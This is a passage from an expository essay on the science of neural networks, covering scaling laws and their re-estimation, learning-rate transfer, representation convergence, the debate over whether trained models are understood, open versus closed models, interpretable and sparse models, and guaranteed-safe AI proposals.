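| Simplified networks that researchers can solve exactly | Networks without non-linear steps learn strong patterns before weak ones | A general solution for non-linear networks |
| Limits of infinite size | Very wide networks train in one of two distinct ways | Proof that real networks approximate these limits |
| Simple empirical laws | Average error falls smoothly with model size and data | A way to derive the numbers in the laws |
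| Settings that researchers can separate from the rest of training | A learning rate chosen on a narrow network suits a wide one | A full account of why this works at ordinary widths |
| Behaviour common to many systems | Different models develop similar activations | An agreed measure of similarity |

The smallest solvable example multiplies an input x by two parameters, p and q, and training should bring their product u to some target s. The learning rule changes p in proportion to q and q in proportion to p, so both change slowly while they are small. If p and q are equal and the steps are tiny, u grows at the rate 2u(s − u). Suppose two such products start at 0.01, one with a target of 3 and the other with a target of 1. The first is halfway to its target after 0.95 units of time and the second after 2.3. In a single layer, both would get halfway at about the same time. Saxe and others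 solved a much more general version in 2014, and researchers have since observed ordinary networks learning simple functions before complicated ones, an order nobody could have found by reading the code.

Work on infinitely wide networks distinguished two training regimes, lazy and rich, and the difference matters to anyone studying a model's internals. In the lazy regime, each parameter hardly moves, and the many tiny changes together alter the output but leave the activations almost the same. In the rich regime, the activations change, and units specialise in patterns in the data. Simon and colleagues repeated an experiment by Chizat and others, training the same 200-unit network twice, first with its output multiplied by 0.1 and then by 30. With the small multiplier, the weights grew and lined up with the patterns the network had to learn. With the large one, they barely moved, though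 the error fell. An interpretability researcher would find no newly learned features in the lazy network, however well it performed.

Researchers have also partly explained a law they first found by measurement. In a simple model with one weight w, the error is a bowl-shaped curve, error = k × w² / 2, where k is the curvature. One training step with learning rate r multiplies w by 1 − r × k. With r = 0.01 and k = 150, the multiplier is −0.5, so w overshoots the bottom but ends up closer to it. With k = 250, the multiplier is −1.5, so w moves further from the bottom at every step. The boundary between these two behaviors is k = 2/r, which is 200 here.

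In 2021 Cohen and others trained three architectures on small photographs, using all the data at every step. The largest curvature of the loss rose to about 2/r, where r is the learning rate, and then hovered there. Damian and others later showed that training does not diverge at that point because the parameters' oscillations push them towards regions where the loss curves less. Researchers have not yet explained why the curvature rises in realistic networks.

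### A formula for the average error

The law with the most practical influence concerns a language model's average error in predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Researchers measure this error, called the loss, with the same logarithm as in Karpathy's name-predicting network. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models at DeepMind, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted this formula to their results:

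L = E + A / N^a + B / D^b

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, because nobody can be sure how a sentence will continue. The other two terms are the extra error due to limited size and limited data. With the published exponent of 0.34 for size, doubling the model multiplies the second term by 2^−0.34, or 0.79, so each doubling removes about a fifth of the remaining error due to limited size. Theory for much simpler networks had suggested an exponent of 0.5, which would remove 29%.

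Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, re-estimated the constants. They did not have the original data, so they recovered 240 training runs from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart. The table applies both sets of constants to Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model that DeepMind trained on 1.4 trillion tokens to test its conclusions.

| | Published in 2022 | Re-estimated in 2024 |
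|---|---|---|
| Constants | E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34, b = 0.28 | E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, a = 0.3478, b = 0.3658 |
| Unavoidable error, E | 1.690 | 1.817 |
| Limited size, A / N^a | 406.4 / 4,868 = 0.083 | 482.01 / 5,915 = 0.081 |
| Limited data, B / D^b | 410.7 / 2,517 = 0.163 | 2085.43 / 27,737 = 0.075 |
| Predicted error, L | 1.94 | 1.97 |

The two predictions differ by less than 2%, and both are roughly equivalent to guessing among seven equally likely tokens. However, the two sets of constants lead to different conclusions about what to do next. With the published constants, two thirds of the avoidable error comes from limited data, compared with only about half with the new ones. For a fixed amount of computing power, the best ratio would be about 70 training tokens per parameter with the published constants and about 20 with the new ones. DeepMind used 20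 for Chinchilla, in line with two other methods in the same paper.

Besiroglu and colleagues traced the discrepancy partly to DeepMind's fitting program, which had stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the training runs instead of adding them up. One of DeepMind's lead authors confirmed this. Rounding the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 also made the fit worse. The published margins of error were so narrow that justifying them would have taken about 600,000 training runs, but DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500.

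The formula's main prediction was nevertheless correct. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had four times as many parameters as Chinchilla but was trained on only 300 billion tokens, using about the same computing power. The formula gives Gopher an error of 1.99 with the published constants and 2.00 with the new ones, so Chinchilla should be better. Chinchilla did predict text better on every part of a large collection called the Pile, although its training text was four times as large and may have included more of the test material.

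Kaplan and others had proposed a different law in 2020. They concluded that a developer with ten times the computing power should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow about equally, by a factor of roughly 3.2. They attribute part of the disagreement to Kaplan's group lowering the learning rate on the same schedule for every model, which made short training runs look worse than they needed to be. Several of the largest models of the period, including GPT-3 and Gopher, were trained on about 300 billion tokens each. Kaplan's curves were smooth too, so a law can fit its data well and still lead to poor advice.

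Neither version of the formula contains a term for any particular ability or fault, so a developer who knew only N and D could not have predicted any of the following results. On an exam covering 57 subjects, Chinchilla averaged 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects and worse in four, including formal logic and college mathematics. On a test of common misconceptions, it answered 43.6% of questions truthfully, compared with Gopher's 29.5%, even though earlier researchers had found that larger models tended to do worse on this test. Its text was on average about as toxic as Gopher's (0.087 on an automatic scale, compared with 0.081).

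Papers differ on how far the formula can be trusted, even for average error. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tested DeepMind's method under various disturbances and confirmed its advice on dividing computing power. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of over 50 papers on such laws, found that choices about training, evaluation and curve fitting can lead to significantly different conclusions, and that researchers often don't report these choices. *Skaling* (2026) included a comparison in which the formula accounted for 99.5% of the variation in one set of training runs, but its error was about three times as large far outside the fitted range as within it. Developers care most about predictions far outside that range, because they want to know how a model will turn out before they pay for it.

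A theory could show where the law must hold and where it should break down. Simon and colleagues concede that nobody can yet derive the exponents from the data and the architecture in realistic settings, or say for certain why the error follows a power law at all. For now, the formula is closer to the Cornish engine tables, which recorded measured performance, than to Carnot's limit, which was derived from theory.

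### Tuning a small model to train a large one

Theory has been more useful for choosing the learning rate, the constant that sets the size of each training step (0.01 in the averaging unit). Training is slow if the rate is too low and unstable if it is too high. Developers look for a good value by trial and error, which is impractical with a model that takes months to train. In the usual set-up they cannot copy the value from a small model either, because the best learning rate falls as the layers get wider.

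When a unit adds up its weighted inputs, the same training step changes its output more if it has more inputs. For example, if every input is 1 and a training step raises every weight by 0.01, the output rises by 0.02 with 2 inputs and by 10 with 1,000. The changes made in training add up in full because they all push the output the same way, whereas the random starting weights partly cancel out, so their sum typically grows only with the square root of the number of inputs. Dividing each change by the number of inputs keeps their total effect on the output the same at any width.

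Greg Yang and others worked out how to adjust every layer of a real network. They wrote the learning rate as a constant times a power of the network's width, and asked which powers would keep training from exploding or stalling in an infinitely wide network. All the powers that did so led to either lazy or rich training. They chose the ones that give rich training, because most tasks require a network to learn features. Since theory determines the power, researchers only have to find the constant, which they do through trials on a small model.

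In 2022 they trained transformers of several widths, and with the new rule the best learning rate stayed nearly the same in all of them. They also tuned a model with 40 million parameters and used its settings for one with 6.7 billion, which beat the published results of the GPT-3 model of that size. The tuning took about 7% as much computing power as the full training run. These results are good evidence that an incomplete theory of training can be useful. The theory strictly applies only to models of infinite width, and as Simon and colleagues acknowledge, it does not fully explain why the method works so well in practice. It also does not predict what the large model will learn once its learning rate is right.

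### Do different models end up alike?

A law of training would be more useful if models built in different ways shared properties that it could describe. Olah's team had only anecdotal evidence of this, from four image networks. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, compared which pictures are treated as similar by 78 vision models with various designs, training data and objectives. For every picture, they listed the pictures with the closest activations in each of two models, then calculated the share that appeared on both lists. If each list has ten pictures and three appear on both, the score is 0.3.

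Huh and colleagues found that the vision models that did best on a range of tasks had the most similar representations, while those of weaker models varied. They then gave vision models pictures from Wikipedia and language models the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely the captions it represented as similar matched the pictures that the vision models represented as similar. They suggest that this is because pictures and captions reflect the same world, and because fewer representations work for a model as it takes on more tasks. If so, capable models should converge on a shared statistical picture of reality, which they named after Plato's ideal forms.

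Part of the reported convergence was an artefact. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that several popular measures give higher scores to larger models even when the models have nothing in common. One such measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the overall pattern of similarities among all the inputs. When the models' activations for 1,000 inputs are random numbers, the simplest version of CKA gives a score of about 0.09 if each model has 100 units in a layer, and about 0.5 if each has 1,000. Layer width does not inflate the overlap between lists of neighbours in this way. With 1,001 inputs, two lists of ten neighbours share on average 1% of their entries by chance.

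Depth also inflates the scores, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers and two 48-layer models have 2,304, so deeper models have more chances of a lucky match. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the data so that, for example, pictures no longer went with their own captions, then repeated the whole comparison, including the choice of the best layers. They did this many times and counted only similarity above the level that shuffling produced.

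After this correction, the convergence in the overall measures largely disappeared. Models still matched on which items were neighbours, even between vision and language models, but no longer on exact distances. Huh and colleagues had relied mainly on neighbours, so a weaker version of their finding survives. Models tend to place the same things near each other, but they don't tend to arrange the whole collection the same way. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) also reports that the link between better performance and greater similarity appears only with the neighbour measure. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the philosophical objection that matching correlations cannot settle what an activation pattern represents. For example, a pattern that responds to horses might represent horses, or it might represent both horses and anything that looks like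 a horse at night.

Some evidence of universality does not depend on measuring activations. Zhang and others found that image generators with quite different architectures produced nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. Results like this make it more plausible that a law found in one kind of network will hold in another. They do not show that the networks work the same way inside, which a catalogue of circuits would require.

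### Objections to a theory of training

People have looked for a theory of neural networks for decades without finding one. Simon and colleagues reply that large, successful networks are recent, that researchers from physics, mathematics and neuroscience have joined the search, and that major sciences have usually taken decades to develop. These points show that past failure does not prove the task impossible. They are weaker support for the claim in the paper's title that there *will* be a theory, since more researchers and better data can also show that a problem is harder than it looked.

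Researchers who favor seeking laws of training first argue that theories of small parts can be useful long before anyone has a theory of the whole. This is their answer to the objection that large language models are too complicated for any theory built from first principles, and learning-rate transfer supports it. But a collection of partial theories, each valid for one setting or one stage of training, would be much less than the unified mechanics they hope for.

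Other critics say that a theory of data is needed more than a theory of networks. Simon and colleagues accept that both are necessary, and point to regularities such as Zipf's law. Under this law, a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, so the second most common word appears about half as often as the first. A theory of data might eventually explain the exponents in the loss formula. But it could not supply particular facts, such as those about balloons, and many questions about a particular model depend on facts of that kind.

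The strongest objection is that people care about a model's behaviour, and laws of training are too remote from it. Simon and colleagues propose a division of labour. Learning mechanics would be the physics of deep learning, mechanistic interpretability would be its biology, and a kind of psychology would study a model's capabilities, personality and goals. They admit that mathematics alone will not capture meaning. Nobody can write down a formula that separates pictures of dogs from pictures of cats, which is why people train networks to do it. They also compare the three fields to Marr's three levels, but the fit is loose because Marr's levels all describe a system at work, whereas learning mechanics mostly addresses Tinbergen's question about development. Even a complete account of training could leave the algorithm a model has learned unknown.

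Simon and colleagues give safety as one reason to seek laws of training, but laws that describe average error are of limited use for it. If a model behaved dangerously in one conversation in a million, its average error would hardly change. The laws might help indirectly, by testing assumptions that interpretability researchers rely on, such as that each feature corresponds to a direction in the activations or that only a few features are active at once. A theory could show under what conditions training produces such features and when a search for them is likely to fail.

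Some people expect AI systems to work out the theory before humans do. Simon and colleagues think human experts, with AI's help, are more likely to make the important advances, but they offer little evidence for this forecast. Their stronger reply is that people who oversee AI systems will need a version of the theory they can understand, whoever finds it, unless they are willing to let the systems oversee themselves.

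None of these answers shows that the study of finished models should wait. Lillicrap and Kording came close to saying that it should, but Simon and colleagues want the two kinds of work to proceed together, and the history of the induction head suggests that they are right. Theorists have built mathematical models of how induction heads form during training, but they could start only after someone had found one in a trained transformer.

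## The case that trained models are already understood

Researchers who study finished models and researchers who seek laws of training both believe that nobody yet understands the models well. Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026) reject this belief in *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*. Mysterianism is the view that people cannot understand the human mind, and the three researchers think it inappropriate at best and malicious at worst to take this attitude to machines that people designed and built. One of their examples is an open letter from March 2023, whose signatories warned of digital minds that "no one – not even their creators – can understand".

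Most researchers in this debate say only that nobody understands the models yet. Critics have called this milder claim mysterian too. In a 2016 workshop talk, *What does it mean to 'understand' what a neural network is doing?*, Yarkoni found it surprising, because the people making the claim plainly knew an enormous amount about their systems, and troubling, because it gave little reason to expect progress. Guest and colleagues likewise reject the statement that we do not know how neural networks work, so their arguments bear on the whole case for empirical study.

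### What the builders know

The builders of a neural network chose its units, how they connect and what signals pass between them, while a neuroscientist has to discover the equivalent facts about a brain. The builders can also trace any output back through every multiplication and addition that produced it. If explaining a mechanism means listing its parts, their arrangement and what each part does, the builders already have the explanation. The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta makes the more limited point that networks are not literally black boxes, because their builders know so much about their architecture and workings.

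Guest and colleagues add that the builders know what a network is for, such as filtering spam, whereas biologists had to work out the purpose of the kidney. The builders even know which mathematical function they want the network to approximate, since they supply the inputs and the target outputs.

In a June 2026 reply, Alon Zakai, who blogs as kripken, grants all of this but argues, as Ku and colleagues do, that the algorithm, the middle of Marr's levels, is still missing. He imagines playing a chess program for money. Knowing that the program looks only three moves ahead would help a great deal, because it would miss any threat that takes four. If it relied on memorised positions, a few odd moves would take it beyond what it had stored. Knowing only that it plays chess would not help, and neither would sitting in front of the computer that runs it.

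Zakai's other example is an app that counts carbohydrates for people with diabetes. Its purpose is obvious and an expert could inspect its binary code, but a patient would still want to know whether the figures come from a reliable database and whether the app accounts for nutrients that block the absorption of others. Ordinary programs can therefore leave the same gap, and engineers routinely find what is missing, so Zakai's argument does not depend on networks being mysterious.

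### One unit and many

Guest and colleagues' most interesting argument starts from logistic regression, a standard statistical method for estimating a probability. With two inputs, its formula is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−z), where z = w1 × x1 + w2 × x2 + b

The formula converts the sum z into a probability p between 0 and 1, with p equal to 0.5 when z is 0. A bank could use this well-understood formula to estimate the chance that a borrower will repay. If x1 is income in units of $10,000 and w1 is 0.7, each extra $10,000 multiplies the odds of repayment by e^0.7, or about 2.

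One unit of a neural network does basically the same calculation as logistic regression, and *Neural Networks*, a chapter of lecture notes from the University of Amsterdam, introduces networks by joining logistic regression units in layers. Guest and colleagues ask what difference it makes to have hundreds or thousands of units instead of one. Adding units introduces no new kind of component, and it seems arbitrary to pick a number of units at which we stop understanding the network.

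A very small problem shows what changes. Suppose a network should answer 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 if both or neither are. Count any p above 0.5 as the answer 1, which means that z must be above 0. A single unit cannot solve this problem:

- To answer 0 when both inputs are 0, it needs b < 0.
- To answer 1 when only one input is 1, it needs w1 + b > 0 and w2 + b > 0.
- Adding the last two conditions gives w1 + w2 + 2b > 0. Since b is negative, w1 + w2 + b is larger still, so the unit also answers 1 when both inputs are 1, which is wrong.

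Three units can detect whether exactly one of two inputs is 1 in more than one way. In the network labelled "at least one, but not both" in the table, a unit with z = 20x1 + 20x2 − 10 detects whether at least one input is 1, and a unit with z = 20x1 + 20x2 − 30 detects whether both are. The output unit has z = 20h1 − 20h2 − 10, where h1 and h2 are the outputs of the first two units. In the network labelled "one without the other", a unit with z = 20x1 − 20x2 − 10 detects when only x1 is 1, and a unit with z = 20x2 − 20x1 − 10 detects when only x2 is 1. The output unit has z = 20h1 + 20h2 − 10.

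| Inputs | Right answer | "At least one, but not both" | "One without the other" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | not in the examples | 1 | 0 |

Both networks consist of the same kind of unit, serve the same purpose and fit the same four examples, yet they give opposite answers to an input that the examples left out. Someone who knew only those shared facts could not predict which answer a trained network would give. Knowing the target function would not help, because the builders specified it only for the four examples. Anyone can find the answer for one of these networks by reading its nine parameters, and researchers have recovered the algorithm of a somewhat larger network that adds numbers as on a clock face. Nobody can do this for a whole model with billions of parameters.

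Zakai makes the same point with general theorems. A large enough network with an extra layer between input and output can approximate any reasonable function. If it also runs in a loop, as chatbots do when they write out intermediate steps, it can in principle carry out any computation that a laptop can. Understanding one unit therefore reveals very little about what many units do together.

These theorems concern what networks could compute, but a particular network may be too small to run the more interesting algorithms, or its training may never produce them. Zakai acknowledges that nobody knows how much of the range of possible algorithms training explores. The theorems remove a reason to assume trained models must be simple, but only experiments can show what a given model does. Experiments on the chess network Leela found evidence that it looks ahead, and they support his position better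 than the theorems do.

### Pendulums and databases

People often cite language models' surprising behavior as proof that nobody understands them. Guest and colleagues answer that every computational system, from pendulums to databases, sometimes behaves in ways people cannot predict or control. A double pendulum, which is one pendulum hanging from the end of another, follows equations that a physics student can write down. Tiny differences in its starting position grow so quickly that nobody can predict where it will be after many swings, but physicists still consider it understood.

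They are right that unpredictability does not prove ignorance, but physicists know more about the double pendulum than its equations. Physicists can explain why long forecasts fail and work out some things the pendulum will never do. For example, a pendulum released from low enough never has the energy to swing either arm over the top. Developers cannot state a comparable limit for a large language model, such as a class of questions it will never answer falsely. Zakai adds that knowing how two billiard balls collide did not tell physicists how huge numbers of particles behave.

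Guest and colleagues hold that networks, like databases, "exclusively house data", and that the one thing people do not understand about a model is the data it stores in compressed form. In a passage quoted in an Italian mailing-list discussion of *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, they describe the change since the 1980s as growth in training data, from 9,000 data points in 1988 to 14 million in 2018 and nearly everything on the internet in 2025. They see no reason why more data should make networks mysterious if the small networks of 1988 were not.

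Zakai replies that a model much smaller than its training data has to compress that data, and that compression needs an algorithm. In an example he borrows from the writer Ted Chiang, the best way to compress a file of a million worked sums is probably to discover the rules of arithmetic and store a calculator program, which would also solve sums that were never in the file. Zakai then imagines a database of chess positions and their results, with a search program that tries every continuation two moves deep when a position is missing. A user cannot tell whether an answer came from the records or from the search. Calling a trained model a database therefore leaves open how it produces its answers.

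The critics of mysterianism also disagree about what is still not understood. Guest and colleagues say it is the stored data. Yarkoni wanted researchers to largely avoid asking what information a network contains and to study its architecture and algorithms, which is closer to Zakai's position.

### A disagreement about a word, and one about facts

Guest and colleagues say that "understanding" is not a technical term in this debate, and that people have co-opted the word to make artificial intelligence seem mysterious and so help sell it. The strongest version of this argument also concerns responsibility, because a company that persuades the public that nobody can understand its product has an excuse when something goes wrong. Zakai agrees that company heads sometimes use "we don't know how it works" as marketing, and that enthusiasts wrongly conclude from it that AI might be conscious,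 but he does not object to the statement itself.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about what "understood" means. For Guest and colleagues, a person understands a network if they know its mechanism, purpose and target function. Zakai treats understanding as a matter of degree that grows as people learn the algorithm, though he accepts the other usage as legitimate. The case for empirical study does not depend on which definition is used. Its first premise is about internal steps and predictions, so someone who regards the model as understood could still accept that premise.

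Robin Hill, on the blog of Communications of the ACM (2023), asks what it would mean to understand a large model. She calls deep learning a "white box" and thinks people find it mysterious because they expect human concepts inside. An image network has no obvious need for a unit that represents a dog's wet nose. People once explained personality by blood, bile, melancholy and phlegm, and nobody would now expect a network to rediscover those. Her warning is useful, but it applies only to explanations that insist on familiar concepts. Olah's team found units that compare fine detail with smooth areas, which nobody had predicted, and could still describe what those units did.

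Guest and colleagues claim that what people do not understand about trained models is the stored data. If so, what is not understood should be roughly the same across networks with the same architecture, objective and training data, and those networks should respond to new material in much the same way. If training can lead to different algorithms, as Zakai believes, such networks could agree on familiar material but disagree on new material.

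McCoy and others ran an experiment of this kind in 2019. They trained 100 copies of BERT, a Google language model, on the same examples to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the random starting values of their final layer and the order of the examples. On the ordinary test, they all scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. The researchers then tested them on sentence pairs with the subject and object swapped, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", where the first does not imply the second. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66%, a spread that the data alone could not account for.

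The same result gives some support to the other factual claim, that networks "can only but provide correlations". The copies that failed had apparently learned a shallow correlation, treating two sentences with the same words as equivalent. To test whether a model can do more than this, Zakai gave a chatbot a short scene about a soldier shouting at a man with an invented name, Crevyzik, and asked what was happening. A new name should confuse a model that relies on which words appeared together in training, but not one that treats names like variables in a program. The chatbot summarised the scene correctly. Zakai also cites a study of mathematical word problems in which language models handled changed names fairly well but changed numbers much less well.

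The evidence on correlations is therefore mixed and probably varies by task. Leela's look-ahead is hard to describe as a mere correlation between positions and good moves. Guest and colleagues could stretch "correlation" to cover any computation a network learns from examples, but then their claim would no longer rule anything out.

### What developers withhold

Guest and colleagues write that "we designed and built them", but few of the people who want to study the leading models helped design or build them. Most researchers have never seen the parameters or training data of the systems behind ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. In *How the machine thinks*, Burrell (2016) distinguishes three reasons an algorithm can be opaque: a company or state keeps it secret, the people affected lack the technical knowledge to read it, or machine learning itself makes it hard to follow at the scale of real use.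 All three can apply when a bank refuses someone a loan. The bank may not disclose its model, the applicant may be unable to read code, and the bank's own engineers may be unable to explain the model's low score.

Each cause needs a different remedy. Disclosure ends secrecy, and teaching or expert help addresses a lack of technical knowledge. Only research can reduce the opacity that comes from machine learning itself. People who say nobody understands AI often confuse these causes, and a company can benefit if the public mistakes its secrecy for a scientific mystery.

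In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) examine how secrecy hinders researchers. They compare closed models, which receive and return text through a hidden procedure, with open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters, the architecture and the code needed to run them. They identify three problems with closed models.

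Companies can change a model without changing its name. Between March and June 2023, the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at recognising prime numbers shifted by up to 60%. Companies also withdraw old models, so nobody outside OpenAI can now repeat the experiments on those versions of GPT-3.5. Michaelov and colleagues know of no provider that guarantees lasting access to fixed versions.

Researchers also cannot tell which part of a closed system produced a result. A chatbot may combine a language model with hidden instructions, filters, web search or a calculator. If the chatbot gets a long multiplication right, either the language model or a calculator may have done the arithmetic.

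Finally, text output leaves out information that researchers need for many tests. In one test, a camper who has forgotten her pillow fills an old sweater with something instead. Researchers want to compare the probabilities that the model gives to "leaves", which is unusual but would work, and "water", which would not. The model's output may contain neither word. Researchers can't reliably get the comparison by asking the model which word is more likely, because it has no direct access to its own probabilities. Asking it to judge sentences is also a different task, and larger and more heavily tuned models tend to have an advantage on it.

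Closed models remain suitable for some purposes. A single output can show that an AI system is able to do a task or that a harm is possible. Mathematicians can check a proof no matter what produced it. Researchers who study how chatbots affect the public generally need to test the products people use. For most other scientific questions, Michaelov and colleagues recommend open-weight models, even when a closed model has higher reported scores.

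| Question | Closed model, text only | Open weights | Open weights, data, code and saved training stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can any system do this task? | yes | yes | yes |
| Would the same model do it again next year? | not reliably | yes, with a stored copy | yes, with a stored copy |
| Did the language model do it, or other software? | no | yes | yes |
| How probable were the answers it did not give? | rarely | yes | yes |
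| Were the test questions in its training data? | no | usually not | yes, by searching the data |
| Which training examples led to the behaviour? | no | usually not | only through further experiments |
| What algorithm produced the behaviour? | no | only through further experiments | only through further experiments |

Much about AI is therefore unknown only because companies choose not to disclose it. Under Peirce's rule, disclosure is an excellent way to advance science, because a company could answer some of these questions by publishing files it already has. But companies would lose a competitive advantage, and people who obtain a model's parameters can retrain it to remove its safeguards. Companies could avoid some of these drawbacks by keeping fixed versions of a model available and reporting its probabilities, without releasing its parameters.

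Access also depends on money. In the Italian mailing-list discussion, one participant argued that a giant network can be understood but not reproduced, because hardly anyone can afford to repeat the calculations that produced it. This limits research because, as Michaelov and colleagues point out, comparing several training runs with different random starts supports stronger conclusions than studying one. Shared facilities help with less expensive work. The National Deep Inference Fabric in the United States, for example, lets researchers examine the activations of widely used open models for free.

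A few language models, including Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM, have been released with their parameters, training data, code and checkpoints saved during training, so the gaps in what people know about them are not due to secrecy. Michaelov and colleagues warn that even this much openness does not ensure that a test measures what it should, or that a correlation inside the model reflects a cause. Nobody has published a full account of the algorithms any of these models uses to answer ordinary questions. A researcher can inspect every number involved when OLMo processes "Crevyzik", but will still need experiments to find out whether the model treats it as a variable.

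## The case for building differently, or not building, what is not understood

A researcher may need days to test how OLMo handles one unfamiliar name, and there are a great many similar questions to answer about a large language model. Some people accept that nobody understands the models and conclude that developers should build something else, prove a system safe before using it, or stop building.

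### Three rules for a court

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin builds models for criminal justice, health care and power grids. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she objected to a common practice in these fields. A company sells a model that nobody can follow, and someone then trains a simple model to imitate it and presents the imitation as an explanation.

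An imitation that matches the original 90% of the time is wrong about one case in ten, and one that always matched would make the original unnecessary. An imitation can also arrive at the same predictions in a different way. ProPublica journalists studied COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. They imitated its scores with a simple model that used race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through race's correlation with age and criminal history.

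Her alternative is a short list of rules that a program called CORELS found in data from Broward County, Florida:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

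CORELS looks for the list with the smallest value of:

share of training cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.01, the program adds a rule only if the rule reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Trying every possible list would take far too long, so CORELS uses mathematical shortcuts to rule out most of them. It found the best list for Broward County in under a minute.

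COMPAS needs more than 130 factors, yet its error rates on the Broward County data are similar to those of the three rules. In 2018, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid similarly found that COMPAS was right about 65% of the time, while a formula using only age and the number of past convictions was right 67% of the time. Long questionnaires also make mistakes more likely. If clerks mistype 1% of the answers, about 73% of forms with 130 answers will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99^130).

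The comparison with COMPAS is less relevant to neural networks than it looks, since COMPAS is opaque because it is secret. As Rudin acknowledges, experts designed it by hand, and people could probably understand it if its owner published it. Her work on New York's electrical grid is better evidence. The algorithms she tried differed in accuracy by at most 1%, but being able to read a model helped researchers find and correct faults in the data, which improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm did.

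Rudin's claim that simple models do as well mainly concerns data in which each column already means something, such as age or prior arrests, rather than text or photographs. For images, she favours networks designed to be readable. One such network classifies a picture by comparing its parts with parts of known examples. Adrian Hoffmann and others tested this network in 2021 and found that ordinary JPEG compression could make it produce matches that made no sense to people. Researchers therefore have to check by experiment whether a network designed to be readable is readable in practice.

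Rudin suggests forbidding black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A milder rule would require companies to report how well interpretable models perform on the same task. Neither rule would remove chatbots from the market, because nobody has built an interpretable model that converses as well as they do.

### Language models with most connections removed

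OpenAI has tried to make a language model more readable by removing most of its connections. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes transformers, trained on Python code, that have nearly all their weights set to zero, which removes the corresponding connections. Training starts with an ordinary dense network. After each step, the program keeps the largest weights in each weight matrix and sets the rest to zero, gradually raising the share of zeros. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 is left.

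In a dense network, one weight can take part in many computations, and one concept can be spread over many units. When connections are scarce, training favors keeping each concept in a few places.

The researchers wrote 20 small tasks, each with two possible continuations. In one, the model must close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they removed as many parts of the network as they could while keeping the loss at 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. Removing a part meant fixing its activation at its average value. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well. When they removed only the circuit, performance collapsed.

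The quotation-mark circuit has just nine connections. One unit is active at any opening mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to predict the correct closing mark.

Another circuit determines whether a list of lists needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far and predicts two brackets if the average is high enough. The average falls as the text gets longer, so two open brackets among 10 tokens give 0.2, but two among 40 give 0.05, which is lower than the 0.1 from a single bracket among 10. The researchers therefore expected the model to make mistakes on long nested lists, and it did. Such lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability, which is good evidence that researchers can learn something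 about ordinary models by studying sparse ones.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computing power than dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. The researchers have not managed to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they doubt that such models will ever match the leading ones. They also spent about a day on each of three circuits, even though they had picked ones that looked simple. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that people can interpret a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights one at a time, unlike in dense models, but it too tested only small networks.

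OpenAI's researchers want to build sparse models mostly so they can study them empirically. They hope to build readable models as capable as GPT-3 and learn from them which circuits to look for in larger systems. They have also trained sparse models alongside a dense one, with a translation between their activations at every layer. When they changed a sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and applied the translated change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to predict the other type.

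### Proof before use

Engineers can sometimes guarantee what a system will do without knowing how it works inside. David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and others proposed in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) that an AI system should come with a quantitative guarantee, such as a proof that it meets a safety requirement or an upper limit on the probability that it will not. The guarantee needs three components:

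- **A world model** describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- **A safety specification** states precisely which effects are acceptable.
- **A verifier** checks that the system meets the specification according to the world model, and produces a proof that others can audit.

Suppose a neural network controls a pump that fills a tank 100 centimetres deep, and the specification is that the tank must never overflow. According to the world model, the pump adds at most 3 centimetres a minute and takes up to 2 minutes to stop. If a simple switch stops the pump at 90 centimetres, engineers can prove from this model that the water won't rise above 96, whatever the network does. But if they forgot to include a second pipe that can add another 5 centimetres, the tank can overflow even though the proof follows correctly from the model.

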